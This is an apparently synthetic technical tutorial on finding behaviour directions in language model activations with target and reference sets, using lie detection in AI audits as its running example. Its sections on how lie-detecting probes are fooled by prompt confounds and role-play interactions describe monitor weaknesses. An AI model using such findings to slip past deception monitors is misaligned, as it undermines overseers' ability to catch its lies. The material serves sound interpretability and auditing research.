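# Isolating target behaviours in language model activations with reference datasets

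## Activations, directions and reference sets

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and uses the final numbers to predict what text comes next. Interpretability researchers study what happens in between, looking for patterns in the numbers that go with a behaviour such as lying, refusing a request or noticing that a conversation is a test. Often they run the model on texts that show the behaviour (the target set) and on texts that do not (the reference set), record the numbers for both, and keep what differs. The result depends on the reference set, so a researcher looking for a pattern that goes with lying can find one that goes with something else.

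### What an activation is

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In most of this research, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. A 200-token reply from GPT-3, which has 96 layers, therefore has about 19,000 activations, and a researcher has to decide which to use or average.

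The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so an activation can only reflect the text up to that point. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with a given emotion. They averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onward, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. Lie detection sometimes requires excluding later tokens instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a detector for dishonest intent, trained on sentences that make simple factual claims. It leaves out the last five tokens of each sentence. At "The blue whale is the...", the text does not yet determine whether the sentence will be true, so the detector cannot rely on recognising false statements.

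Middle layers usually work best. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects results on sentiment, political slant, truthfulness and refusal that mostly agree. It lists the reason as an open problem, since existing theory mainly covers the last layer.

### Directions and their two uses

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The idea that a direction could represent a property owes much to work on word vectors in 2013, which found that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". This pattern does not always hold. Lee and colleagues point out that one set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Some properties also do not form a single direction. For example, language models appear to arrange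 the days of the week in a circle. The survey concludes that a claim like "lying is a direction" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the model, the layer, the texts and what counts as lying.

Researchers do two things with a direction. To detect a property, they project an activation onto the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, take the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation a = (3, 1):

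a · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

A higher score counts as more of the property. To steer the model, they add the direction to its activations while it writes, at some chosen strength. With a strength of 5:

a + 5d = (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5)

The projection has now risen from 2.6 to 7.6. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to one that began "you are so beautiful". The same direction can be used both to monitor a trait and to suppress it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

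The two uses support different conclusions, though. If a projection tracks lying, the activations contain information about lying. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention such as steering.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations. Training sets one weight for each number in the activation, plus a cut-off. With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a cut-off of 2, the probe would classify the activation above, which scores 2.6, as a lie. A probe's results depend heavily on which distinction its labels draw. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on games of Othello, where probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for the current player's stones versus the opponent's reached 99%.

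Two measures come up often, cosine similarity and AUROC. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, have a cosine similarity of 0.71. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, such as lies and honest answers. An AUROC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 90% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

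"The lying direction" is shorthand, because a model can have many directions that encode deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found such a direction, removed it and looked for another. They counted 20 in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

### Six references for one behaviour

Suppose an auditor wants to find a direction for lying. On a standard definition, an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition by treating a model's belief as whatever it consistently answers as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Answers that contradict that belief can then form the target set. The auditor must still choose a reference set, and researchers have done so in at least six ways.

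The obvious candidate is the opposite behaviour, honest answers. One of the eight existing detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested learned from short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The simplest calculation on two such sets is a difference of means, the average activation on the target set minus the average on the reference set. (Other methods, such as contrastive PCA, also compare how much the activations vary within each set.)

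Matched pairs are a stricter version of the same thing. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) ran a model on two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the other letter. It took the difference in activations at that letter and averaged it over many questions. This is meant to cancel everything the two copies have in common. Lie detectors have used more than one kind of matched pair. Some learned from the same factual sentence placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the prompt varied. Another learned from truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. These two kinds of pair leave different things in the direction.

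Neutral text is a looser reference. For a "weddings" direction, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, uses a model's ordinary responses to the same set of assorted instructions for every concept. Random or unrelated text is looser still. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) computes one version of its directions for mathematical concepts by subtracting activations for text about history, biology, cooking, law and music.

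Researchers studying many concepts at once can use the average over all of them, called the grand mean, as the reference. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with 171 emotions, so their direction for "desperate" represents how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general. An auditor could do the same with behaviours such as lying, flattery, refusal and honest mistakes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a related shortcut for cases without matched counterexamples, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, including the target texts.

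For the last kind of reference, a researcher runs two models, or two training stages of one model, on the same text and compares their activations. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a broadly similar investigation of how internal representations changed during training. This kind of comparison is about what training changed in the model, which may or may not be related to lying.

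### How a reference misleads

Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, so the direction also includes any property other than the behaviour that is more common in one set, called an unshared confound. When the reference for a mathematical concept is text about cooking and law, for instance, much of what remains after subtraction represents mathematics in general. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports that unrelated concepts then get nearly parallel directions. The confound is harder to notice in the *AXBENCH* recipe, where GPT-4o mini writes the target texts and the model under study writes the reference texts. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as in concept, and a direction computed from them could pick up some of the difference in style. Steering adds any topic or writing style in the direction to the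 model along with the concept, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

The prompt is an especially troublesome confound in detecting lies. von Klinski and colleagues collected false answers by giving models prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and true answers by giving them "You are a helpful assistant", so the prompts alone were enough to separate the two sets perfectly. An existing detector, trained on the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, reached an AUROC of 0.862 on these answers with Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the same flat-earther-style prompts, its score dropped to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The prompt may not account for the whole drop, because the change also meant that the true answers were less likely than the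 false ones and followed the prompt less closely. Still, a detector trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt barely changed (0.906 to 0.901), as one would expect if matching the prompt in training had helped. That detector later failed a test of a different confound.

Sometimes the behaviour and the confound coincide in every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers training data in which the true answer is always the answer that the prompt calls for. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer then have identical labels, so they are the same probe. More data of this kind cannot separate them, because that requires examples where the two answers differ.

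The opposite problem is a shared confound, a property that both sets have in equal measure. It cancels out when the sets are compared, which is usually the point of a careful reference, but the direction may not work where the property is missing. Two of the detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* learned from the same true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations. The first was trained on the statements as bare text. The second was trained on them as chat replies, and the researchers also took the activation from the token that ends the model's turn. On the answers from the flat-earthers and other personas, which are all chat replies, the first detector scored 0.628 and the second 0.899. Comparing the true and false statements in the first training set could not have revealed that the result depended on bare text, because both kinds of statement were in that format.

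Cancelling can also remove part of the behaviour. If the "honest" reference answers are full of flattery and evasion, the direction loses whatever those share with lying. Cleaning up a direction afterwards carries the same risk. Sofroniew and colleagues found that unrelated properties sometimes influenced their emotion directions, so they removed from them the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which tests a similar step, warns that it may discard information about sentiment too.

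These errors are serious in an audit because the auditor wants to know whether the model lies, not whether its prompts look unusual. A detector that has learned to recognise unusual prompts will flag an honest answer from a model playing a pirate and miss a lie in an ordinary customer-service chat. It will also score very well on any test set that pairs lies with unusual prompts as its training set did. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which treats lie detection as an auditing task, takes two relevant precautions. It gives its probes the question and the reply but never the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Where the data allow, it also tests each probe on types of lie that were absent from its training, to see whether the probe detects lying in general or only the type in its target set.

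## Theory: what a difference of averages contains

A few lines of algebra show most of the errors that a bad reference set causes and how large they are. The algebra also shows one error that remains even when the two sets match on every confound.

### The additive model

Suppose that each activation h is a sum of parts. One part is a constant offset m, which is there whatever the text. A text that shows the behaviour also has a behaviour vector b. Each confound, such as topic or length, contributes its own vector c in the texts that have it, and a noise term e covers everything else that varies from text to text:

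h = m + s b + z₁ c₁ + z₂ c₂ + … + e

The switch s is 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and each z is 1 or 0 in the same way for its confound. Most real properties come in degrees, in which case the switches become amounts and the rest of the argument still works. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this model with one behaviour vector, an offset and noise.

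Now average over the target set. The offset is the same in every text, so it stays as it is. The average of s is the share of target texts that show the behaviour, and the average of each z is the share that have that confound. The reference average has the same form with its own shares. Subtracting it cancels m and leaves:

difference of means = (behaviour rate in target − behaviour rate in reference) × b
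+ (confound rate in target − confound rate in reference) × c, for each confound
+ sampling error

As an example, take three perpendicular axes of equal scale, for lying, for a topic (say, finance) and for length. Every target text contains a lie, 90% are about finance and 80% are long. Leaving out the offset, the target average is (1, 0.9, 0.8). The direction then depends on the reference:

| Reference set | Reference average | Difference of means | Cosine with lying |
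|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.71 |
| Matched honest text | (0, 0.9, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Matched, but half of it lies | (0.5, 0.9, 0.8) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Matched, but all of it lies | (1, 0.9, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined |

With random text as the reference, topic and text length account for half of the direction's squared length. Real confounds can distort the direction more, because a confound's contribution also depends on the length of its vector. If the finance vector were five times as long as the lying vector, a matched reference whose share of finance texts was off by 10 percentage points would lower the cosine to 0.89.

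Lies in the reference set shrink the vector without changing its direction, as the third row shows, but they do not shrink the sampling error, which the table leaves out. Suppose that an activation has 4,000 numbers, that each varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 among texts of the same kind, and that each set has 500 texts. The error then has a typical length of 0.4. If the true behaviour vector has length 1, its cosine with the estimated vector is about 0.93, and if it has length 0.5, the cosine drops to 0.78. An auditor with a contaminated reference set therefore needs more data to get an equally accurate direction, and if the contamination is complete, no amount of data will help.

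The same arithmetic applies to contrast pairs, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages (*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, 2026). Pairing matches the confounds and also cancels any noise that the two halves of a pair share. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector. A popular alternative, which looks for the direction in which the paired differences vary most, fails in this case because identical differences do not vary.

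### The offset and mean-centring

A steering vector that is just the average of the activations on the target set, with nothing subtracted, still contains the offset, which is large in many models. If activations were spread evenly around the origin, two activations from unrelated text would have a cosine similarity near 0 on average. Jorgensen and colleagues found substantially higher averages in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and smaller but non-zero ones in Llama 2. The offset matters in newer models too. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow a great deal from early to late layers, and that most of that growth is in their average.

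It is less clear why activations sit so far from the origin. In the blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) guesses, without testing it, that this offset lets the model represent how strongly a feature is present. Before a layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm rescales the activation to a standard length. Without an offset, a weak feature such as (0.5, 0) and a strong one such as (5, 0) would both become (1, 0), so the layer would receive the same input for both. With an offset of (0, 10), they would become roughly (0.05, 1) and (0.45, 0.89), which preserves a difference between them.

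Mean-centring removes the offset by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary text. To show the effect, Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres, averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on each genre at layer 29, and looked up which words each average pointed toward most strongly. Without centring, the top five words were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". They then subtracted the average activation on 200 texts taken from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. After this, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction list included "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". The uncentred averages also contained information about genre, but the much larger offset had determined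 the ranking.

Centring also improved steering. The researchers tested vectors meant to make GPT-J carry out a simple task, such as giving a country's capital. At layer 15, the average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% without centring and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English–French translation, and at some layers centring did not help. The researchers expected the largest gains where the offset was largest but did not find this pattern, so the size of the offset does not fully explain the gains.

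In the additive model, mean-centring is a difference of means with general web text as the reference. It removes m but keeps every property that is more common in the target set than on the web. For the fantasy stories, these properties include being a story and being written by GPT-3.5. Centring on a grand mean has a similar weakness, as Xenos and colleagues found when they skewed the target texts toward one topic.

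### Isolating one feature among several

ojorgensen's post uses the same kind of sum to explain "counterbalanced subtraction", the practice of subtracting a second, chosen activation from the first, as in "Love" minus "Hate". It writes the average activation on sports stories as

sports stories = sports + story + offset

Subtracting only the offset from the average over sports stories leaves sports + story. Subtracting the average over stories of various genres, which is roughly story + offset, leaves sports. In GPT-2 XL, the centred sports vector pointed toward words that suit dramatic stories in general, such as "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding". The vector with other stories subtracted pointed toward "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

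That comparison may overstate the gain. The post says both lists come from layer 29, but the later paper prints the "swirling" list under layer 1, and its own centred list for layer 29 already includes "victorious" and "cheering". The change from "cheering" to "Wembley" still fits the explanation, but it is smaller and was judged by reading short lists of words.

The average over various genres is a grand mean, and it contains some of the target itself. With three equally common genres whose vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, subtracting the grand mean from the sports average leaves

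⅔ sports − ⅓ fantasy − ⅓ science fiction

This has a cosine of 0.82 with the sports vector. With K genres the cosine is √((K − 1)/K), so the problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. For the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied, the cosine would be 0.997 if the emotions were perpendicular, but they are not. If many of the 171 are similar to desperation, the grand mean contains more of what they share, and subtracting the mean removes it.

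If love and hate are separate features, and not opposite ends of one, "Love" minus "Hate" gives the direction love − hate. This steers toward love and away from hate, and its cosine with love alone is 0.71. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* similarly distinguishes a contrast with the opposite category from a contrast with a reference set in which the property is absent. In lie detection, if emphatic honesty is a feature of its own, a direction computed from lies and emphatically honest answers gives lies a score of 1, emphatic honesty −1 and a plain factual answer 0. A cut-off halfway between the two training sets would also be 0, the score of the ordinary answers that make up most of a monitor's input.

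### When the behaviour and the confound interact

So far, a behaviour has added the same vector in every context. It may not. Lying while playing a character could change a model's activations differently from lying in its own voice. To allow for this, add an interaction term g, which appears only when the behaviour and the confound occur together. The average activations in the four possible cases are then:

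- neither: m
- behaviour only: m + b
- confound only: m + c
- both: m + b + c + g

This form fits any four averages exactly because it has four vectors to adjust. The additive model adds the assumption that g is zero, which can be false.

Suppose that an auditor collects lies told in role-play and, as a careful reference, honest answers given in role-play. The confound is present throughout both sets, so c cancels as intended:

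(m + b + c + g) − (m + c) = b + g

Outside role-play, the difference between lies and honest answers is b, so the direction the auditor has found is correct only for role-play. If role-play occurs in only a fraction q of each set, the result is b + qg. The matched reference in the table above, which seemed perfect, would give b + 0.9g for its interaction with finance, plus a similar term for length.

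The error can be large. Let b = (1, 0) and g = (−0.8, 1.2), so that the direction from the role-play data is (0.2, 1.2). After rescaling this direction to length 1, the average projections of lies and honest answers differ by 1.22 in role-play but only 0.16 in ordinary chat. With realistic noise, the detector would miss most lies in ordinary chat. Neither additional nor held-out role-play data would reveal the problem, because g is present in all of it. A shared confound can therefore bias an audit even though it cancels in the comparison.

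There is direct evidence of such interactions in language models, though it concerns grammar rather than lying. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies words such as "walk" that can be nouns or verbs. It splits each word's average activation in each role into a grand mean, a part for the word, a part for the role and an interaction. In the deepest layer of six small models, the interaction made up 10–25% of the structure other than the grand mean. The part for the role, the nearest thing here to a behaviour direction, made up only 4–8%. After the researchers removed that shared direction, a probe trained on a single word still told its noun uses from its verb uses at least about 90% of the time. For subjects versus objects, the interaction was smaller (5–9%).

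The results also support part of the toy example. The word and role components were nearly perpendicular, like the example's three axes. The interaction was not perpendicular to them, so g can weaken a direction, as it did in the role-play example.

Some interaction may be unavoidable. Houghton and colleagues also trained very small networks on artificial languages. Linear networks cannot produce an interaction, but networks with a nonlinear step developed a detectable one in 45% of runs even when the language was purely additive, compared with the 5% that the test would produce by chance. These interactions were tiny, typically about half a percent of the structure.

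A model's computations can also depend on interactions. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts in which an event runs from one month to another, and asked when an equally long event starting in a third month would end. The gap between the first two months depends on both months, so it can only be in an interaction term. Removing the interaction between those two months around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy, and so did removing the three-way interaction from about layer 18. Removing the other two pairwise interactions made little difference, although they were just as neatly organised, so the model doesn't necessarily need every interaction found in its activations.

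### Pure insertion in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem decades earlier. To find the brain regions behind a mental process, they scanned people during a task that involves the process and during a matched task that does not, then subtracted one scan from the other. They called this cognitive subtraction. It relies on an assumption called pure insertion, that adding one process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. In the notation above, pure insertion means that g = 0.

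Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that the assumption does not hold for the brain, and that researchers should test it with factorial designs, which include every combination of the properties. In their own factorial experiment, people saw either objects or non-objects, and either named what they saw or just said "yes". Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. A researcher who had tested name retrieval only on non-objects would have concluded that the region was not involved in it.

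With all four averages in hand, an auditor can compute two useful quantities. Moessnang, in *Experimental design*, a set of teaching slides, gives the contrasts for the brain-imaging experiment. Translated to lying and role-play, the interaction is

(lies in role-play + honest answers outside it) − (honest answers in role-play + lies outside it) = g

The main effect, b + g/2, is the difference between lies and honest answers, averaged over the two contexts. Friston and colleagues recommend it as the best measure of a process independent of the others. If g is large, however, b + g/2 may fit neither context well, and the auditor may need a direction for each. A factorial design lets the auditor measure g but not remove it. Researchers have since applied such designs to behaviours in language models.

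Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, warns that the label given to a result can describe an interaction as if it were a single function. Suppose a brain region responds more to words than to strings of made-up characters. Calling it a "word-form area" would be a mistake if the region responds to any string of letters, and does so more strongly when the person is also retrieving the sound of a word. A "lying direction" computed from one kind of conversation could be mislabelled in the same way.

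Choosing a control task was also difficult. Moessnang's slides compare naming the person in a photograph with naming the person's gender. Both tasks use the same picture, which removes every visual confound. However, people may recognise a famous face without being asked, so the control task can contain the process under study, like the contaminated reference set in the table above.

### Difference of means versus trained probes

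A difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each set. Trained probes use this information. The simplest formula that does so is the linear discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹ × (difference of means)

Σ is the within-set covariance. It records how much each number in the activation varies among texts of the same kind, and how much each pair of numbers varies together.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. On average, lies exceed honest answers by 1 on the first number and by 0 on the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each set, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because long replies raise both. The discriminant then points along (1, −0.8), which uses the second number to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The same direction is a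 poor choice for steering, because part of the push lowers a number that is unrelated to lying.

Correcting for covariance can also make a confound worse. Suppose instead that the difference of means is (1, 1), where the first number tracks lying and the second tracks the system prompt. Within each set, lying has a variance of 0.25, while the prompt is almost constant and has a variance of 0.01. The discriminant then gives lying a weight of 4 and the prompt a weight of 100, so the probe mainly detects the prompt. This fits the finding of *Probing the Probes* (2025) that linear classifiers trained to recognise a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with it.

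Under some conditions, the choice of method does not matter. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of a biased die, where each die counts as a task. They tested whether the additive model holds, meaning that after a long enough sequence the activation is the sum of an overall average, a vector for the task and a vector for the latest token. Where it holds, class averages, discriminants and linear probes all recover the same task vectors. For sequences with hidden nested brackets, the activations did not settle into this form, and the usual ways of extracting task vectors failed.

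Ordinary text in a large model is a messier case, and there the methods disagree. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means), rescaled to length 1

Adding λI raises the variance of every number by λ before the adjustment. When λ is very large, the differences in variance no longer matter and the result is the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the covariance affects the result more. When there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, Σ has no inverse, so even the smallest values of λ do not give the exact discriminant. The researchers measured λ in units of τ, the average within-set variance per number.

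They tested truthfulness with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment with Yelp reviews. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To compare steering fairly, they set each direction's strength so that it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise one direction could appear to steer better just because it was applied more strongly.

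In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ, so no single direction was best at both tasks. In a wider sweep over layers, the best steering region was, as expected, closer to the difference of means than the best detection region in 59 of 60 cases.

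It is less clear how much a user loses by steering with a probe. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ divided by that of the difference of means. For the "matched" column, the researchers did a second run with the same text format for probing and steering.

| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
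| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The advantage of an intermediate direction clearly depends on the texts. In the original sentiment runs, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts were 24-word openings followed by "Overall, the experience was". An intermediate direction then steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.30 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker baseline, since removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference of means to a third. The gap between the best regions for detection and steering remained after all of these changes.

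Sadeghi and Becker's explanation matches the two-number example. The best detector differs from the difference of means because it also cancels noise. But when the detector's score rises from one text to the next, the activations change, on average, along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested the prediction that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects behaviour. The directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong, which is not enough to make up for the low cosines. Across the family, predicted and measured steering effects had correlations of 0.91–1.00. The predicted effects were too small for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, and throughout for Gemma, so other components of these directions also steer.

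The study covers closed-form directions, not probes trained in the usual way, and it computed and tested its truthfulness directions on the same benchmark. For a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer, the best probe steered 73–100% as strongly as the difference of means. Still, an auditor who wants to detect lies and then suppress them should probably compute a separate direction for each task from the same data.

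Neither direction can correct for a bad reference set, because every member of the family is the difference of means multiplied by a matrix. If lying is equally common in both sets, the difference has no lying component for the matrix to amplify, and if role-play is present throughout, g remains in the difference. Contrastive PCA starts from the variation within each set instead, so it can find a property whose average is the same in both.

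## Theory: subtracting the reference set's variation

Suppose half of the target texts are glowing reviews and half are scathing ones, while every reference text is a lukewarm review. Praise and criticism can cancel out in the target average, making the difference of means zero. But the target activations still vary much more than the reference activations along the axis from criticism to praise. Contrastive PCA looks for such differences in spread.

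### Variance, covariance and PCA

To measure the spread of a set along a direction v of length 1, a researcher subtracts the set's average from each activation, projects the results onto v, and averages the squared projections. This is the variance along v. The set's covariance matrix, written C here, gives the variance along any direction:

variance along v = vᵀ C v

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the most variance, then the direction with the most variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning. The variance along each component is its eigenvalue.

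PCA on a target set alone finds whatever varies most, which may be unrelated to the behaviour. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows this with 5,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s laid over photographs of grass. The first two principal components mostly captured variation in the grass, and the 0s and 1s overlapped when plotted on them.

### Contrastive PCA

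Their method uses a reference set, here 5,000 photographs of grass without digits, to discount the unwanted variation. It has three steps:

1. Centre each set on its own average and compute its covariance matrix.
2. Multiply the reference matrix by a number α, which is zero or more, and subtract the result from the target matrix.
3. Take the eigenvectors of this new matrix that have the largest eigenvalues.

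The first eigenvector is the direction with the highest value of

score = variance in target − α × variance in reference

With α = 2, the 0s and 1s formed two separate clusters.

For a language model, imagine three perpendicular axes for topic, behaviour and noise. Since the axes do not vary together, they are themselves the eigenvectors, and each one's score is simple arithmetic:

| Axis | Target variance | Reference variance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
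|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | −8 |
| Behaviour | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA, and the first component is the topic. The behaviour becomes the first component when 3 − 0.5α exceeds 10 − 9α, or α is above about 0.82.

Now suppose that the behaviour varies just as much in the reference set, with a variance of 3. At α = 1 it scores 0, and the topic again scores highest, with 1. No other α helps, because the topic scores highest until α reaches 1.125 and the noise axis does after that. If the contamination is milder, a narrow range of α works. For instance, if the behaviour's reference variance is 2, the behaviour scores highest only when α is between 1 and 2.

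A good reference set therefore contains the variation that the researcher wants to remove but not the variation of interest. It does not have to match the target closely. Abid and colleagues got similar results when they replaced photographs of grass with photographs of bikes or the sky, because the brightness of neighbouring pixels is correlated in much the same way in all of them. They also suggest comparing a mixed group with a uniform one. An auditor could use a mixture of honest and dishonest replies as the target set and only honest replies as the reference set. The auditor would not need to know which target replies were lies, because the method finds patterns within the target set instead of separating it from the reference set. In one of the paper's examples, the target set was protein measurements from mice that had received shocks, including some mice with Down syndrome. With unshocked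 mice as the reference set, contrastive PCA mostly separated the mice with Down syndrome from the others, which standard PCA had failed to do.

### Choosing α

There is no single correct α, so Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each value they compute the leading directions, usually two so that the data can be plotted on a plane. They measure how closely each pair of the resulting planes aligns, group similar planes, and keep one typical α from each group. In their experiments this left three plots to examine. This is a sensible way to explore data, but an auditor who keeps the plot in which known lies stand out best has used those lies to choose the directions and needs new lies to test them.

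As α grows, a direction's ranking depends less on high variance in the target set and more on low variance in the reference set. If the example had a fourth axis with a variance of only 0.01 in both sets, that axis would outscore the behaviour once α exceeded about 6.1. Every score would be negative by then, which is a useful warning sign because it means that even the highest-scoring direction has less variance in the target set than α times its variance in the reference set.

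When α is infinite, the method first discards every direction in which the reference set varies, then runs ordinary PCA on what remains of the target set. This is risky with language models. If an activation has 4,000 numbers and the reference set has 500 texts, the texts vary in at most 499 dimensions, leaving at least 3,501 with no variation. Most of these would show some variation if there were more texts. A confound that happens not to vary across the 500 texts would therefore remain in the target set.

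### Probabilistic versions

Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, start from an explicit account of how the two sets arise. If x is a target activation and y is a reference activation, their model is

x = S z + W t + μ_target + noise
y = S z + μ_reference + noise

The columns of S are directions in which both sets vary, and the columns of W are directions in which only the target set varies. The random amounts z and t differ from text to text. In the basic version, all of these amounts are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. The covariances are then

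target covariance = S Sᵀ + W Wᵀ + σ² I
reference covariance = S Sᵀ + σ² I

Subtracting the second from the first leaves W Wᵀ, so if the model is correct and there are enough texts, contrastive PCA with α = 1 recovers the directions in W.

The assumptions are strict, though. Shared properties must vary by the same amount in both sets. In the worked example, the topic has a variance of 10 in the target set and 9 in the reference set, so a model that fits both matrices exactly attributes the extra 1 to variation unique to the target set. Any variation in lying within the reference set would also count as shared and go into S. The model adds the two kinds of variation, so it has no term for an interaction, such as lying changing the activations differently in role-play. However, it can handle missing data, and Severson and colleagues give versions that resist outliers or choose the number of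 shared directions automatically.

Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, take a different approach. They describe both sets with the same directions W, as

x = W z + noise
y = W z + noise

and choose W and σ² to maximise

p(target set | W, σ²) / p(reference set | W, σ²)^γ

The resulting W fits the target set well and the reference set badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is not a standard likelihood ratio, which would compare two explanations of the same data. Its exact solution is the set of directions that contrastive PCA finds with α = γm/n, where n is the number of target texts and m is the number of reference texts.

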